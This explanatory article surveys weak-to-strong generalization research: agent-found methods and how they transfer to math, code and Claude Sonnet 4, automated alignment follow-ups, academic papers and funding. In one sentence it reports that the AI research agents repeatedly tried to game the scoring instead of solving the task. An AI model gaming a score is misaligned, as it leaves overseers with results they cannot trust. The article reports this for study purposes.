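Much of this recombines older work. The first method starts from Contrast-Consistent Search, a technique for finding such a direction without labels that Burns had published in 2022, before the weak-to-strong paper. The researchers single out the third method as an example of an idea that seemed alien to them, but Shin, Cooper and Sala had used its name, "overlap density", in 2024 for a related way of choosing data. The agents calculate overlap density differently.

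The second method works by weighing two sources of evidence. Suppose the strong model, before training, gives response A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the corrected label still favors A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such examples, the chance falls to 0.21, and the label favors B. The student trains on these corrected labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's errors, and repeats the process once more.

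### Whether the methods work elsewhere

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on tasks not used in the search, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging math solutions and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about twice what the researchers' own tuning had achieved on code. The other recovered 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

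They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems and a dataset about which responses people found helpful. The half-point gain was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasized this failure, reporting that the results had "vanished in production".

However, the experiment with Sonnet 4 did not test the agents' best method, which had scored 0.97. Anthropic described the method it used as the agents' most effective in its announcement, but according to the technical report it was the one that corrects the teacher's labels, which had scored 0.78. That method needs the strong model's initial guesses to be informative, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked it only to pick A or B in a single word, and they think letting it reason first might have helped. Nobody has reported trying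 the 0.97 method on a model of that size.

The agents also repeatedly tried to game the scoring instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

### Why the problem suited automation

Agents could work on this problem largely unsupervised because each training run took less than two hours and the server graded the result with a single number. Nobody had to read an agent's work before it tried the next idea. Anthropic suggests that enough quick attempts may make up for a lack of judgment about which ideas are promising.

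The features that Burns had advertised to newcomers in 2023, such as a score to beat, also let an AI agent start quickly.

As in other weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers could calculate the score only because they knew the right answers. The score could not show whether a small model's mistakes resemble people's, or whether a student would behave differently when nobody could check its work. Someone still has to answer those questions before trusting a method on a superhuman model. How well the experiment represents the real problem matters more as the agents make PGR easier to raise.

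Anthropic deliberately chose a neat problem and says that most alignment problems are much messier. It hopes that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents on work that is hard to grade, such as deciding how to scope a research project. That plan needs methods that work reliably on new tasks and larger models, and the results on code and Sonnet 4 do not yet show that the methods do this.

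*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no agent tries to cheat, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Developers would then believe that they had aligned a system when they had not. Such errors are much easier to find in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the correct answers are known. The risk returns when researchers use the results to decide how to supervise a model whose answers they cannot check.

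A follow-up in August 2026 again used problems that can be scored, but without a weak teacher. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people with AI safety experience, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

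### Research outside the AI companies

There is no complete count of papers on weak-to-strong generalization, but the review of earlier research in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from May 2026, gives a rough measure. Excluding OpenAI's own paper and repeat citations, it cites 9 papers from 2024, 20 from 2025 and 1 from 2026.

The total of 30 is a minimum, since the researchers chose papers relevant to their own work and could not include anything published later. They often used the date of formal publication, so some of the 20 papers from 2025 had circulated earlier, such as Wu and Sahai's in 2024. The low figure for 2026 does not indicate a decline, because at least five more papers appeared that year: the May paper itself, one by Awano and Suzuki, Anthropic's April experiment, and two on random feature networks, in March and October.

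The work is also spread across several countries. The May paper came from universities in China and Singapore, and Awano and Suzuki work in Tokyo. Awano and Suzuki call weak-to-strong generalization a "workhorse" for studying how imperfect supervision can still bring out useful behavior. Theorists like them mainly use it as a model of learning that they can analyze mathematically, much as Burns had predicted.

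Few funders other than OpenAI have publicly backed projects specifically on weak-to-strong generalization, although government research agencies have supported some of the theory. One exception is FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that also gives grants, with $12 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its *Grantmaking* page lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, mainly in games such as chess and Go. FAR.AI does not state the amount. At the time, it considered only researchers nominated by established experts, so newcomers could not apply directly as they could for a Fast Grant.

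Games are a good setting for studying weak-to-strong generalization because machines already play them better than anyone. A person trying to follow a superhuman chess program really is the weaker party, whereas most experiments use a small model to stand in for people. The result of a game also shows which side played better, even if no one watching understands why.

Anthropic has also supported newer researchers through its Fellows Program, which pays people to work on AI safety projects with its staff. The program helped support the April experiment, the August follow-up and the stress test by Canavan and colleagues. Fellows work on questions close to those Anthropic studies, much as the Fast Grants invited academics to work on OpenAI's questions.
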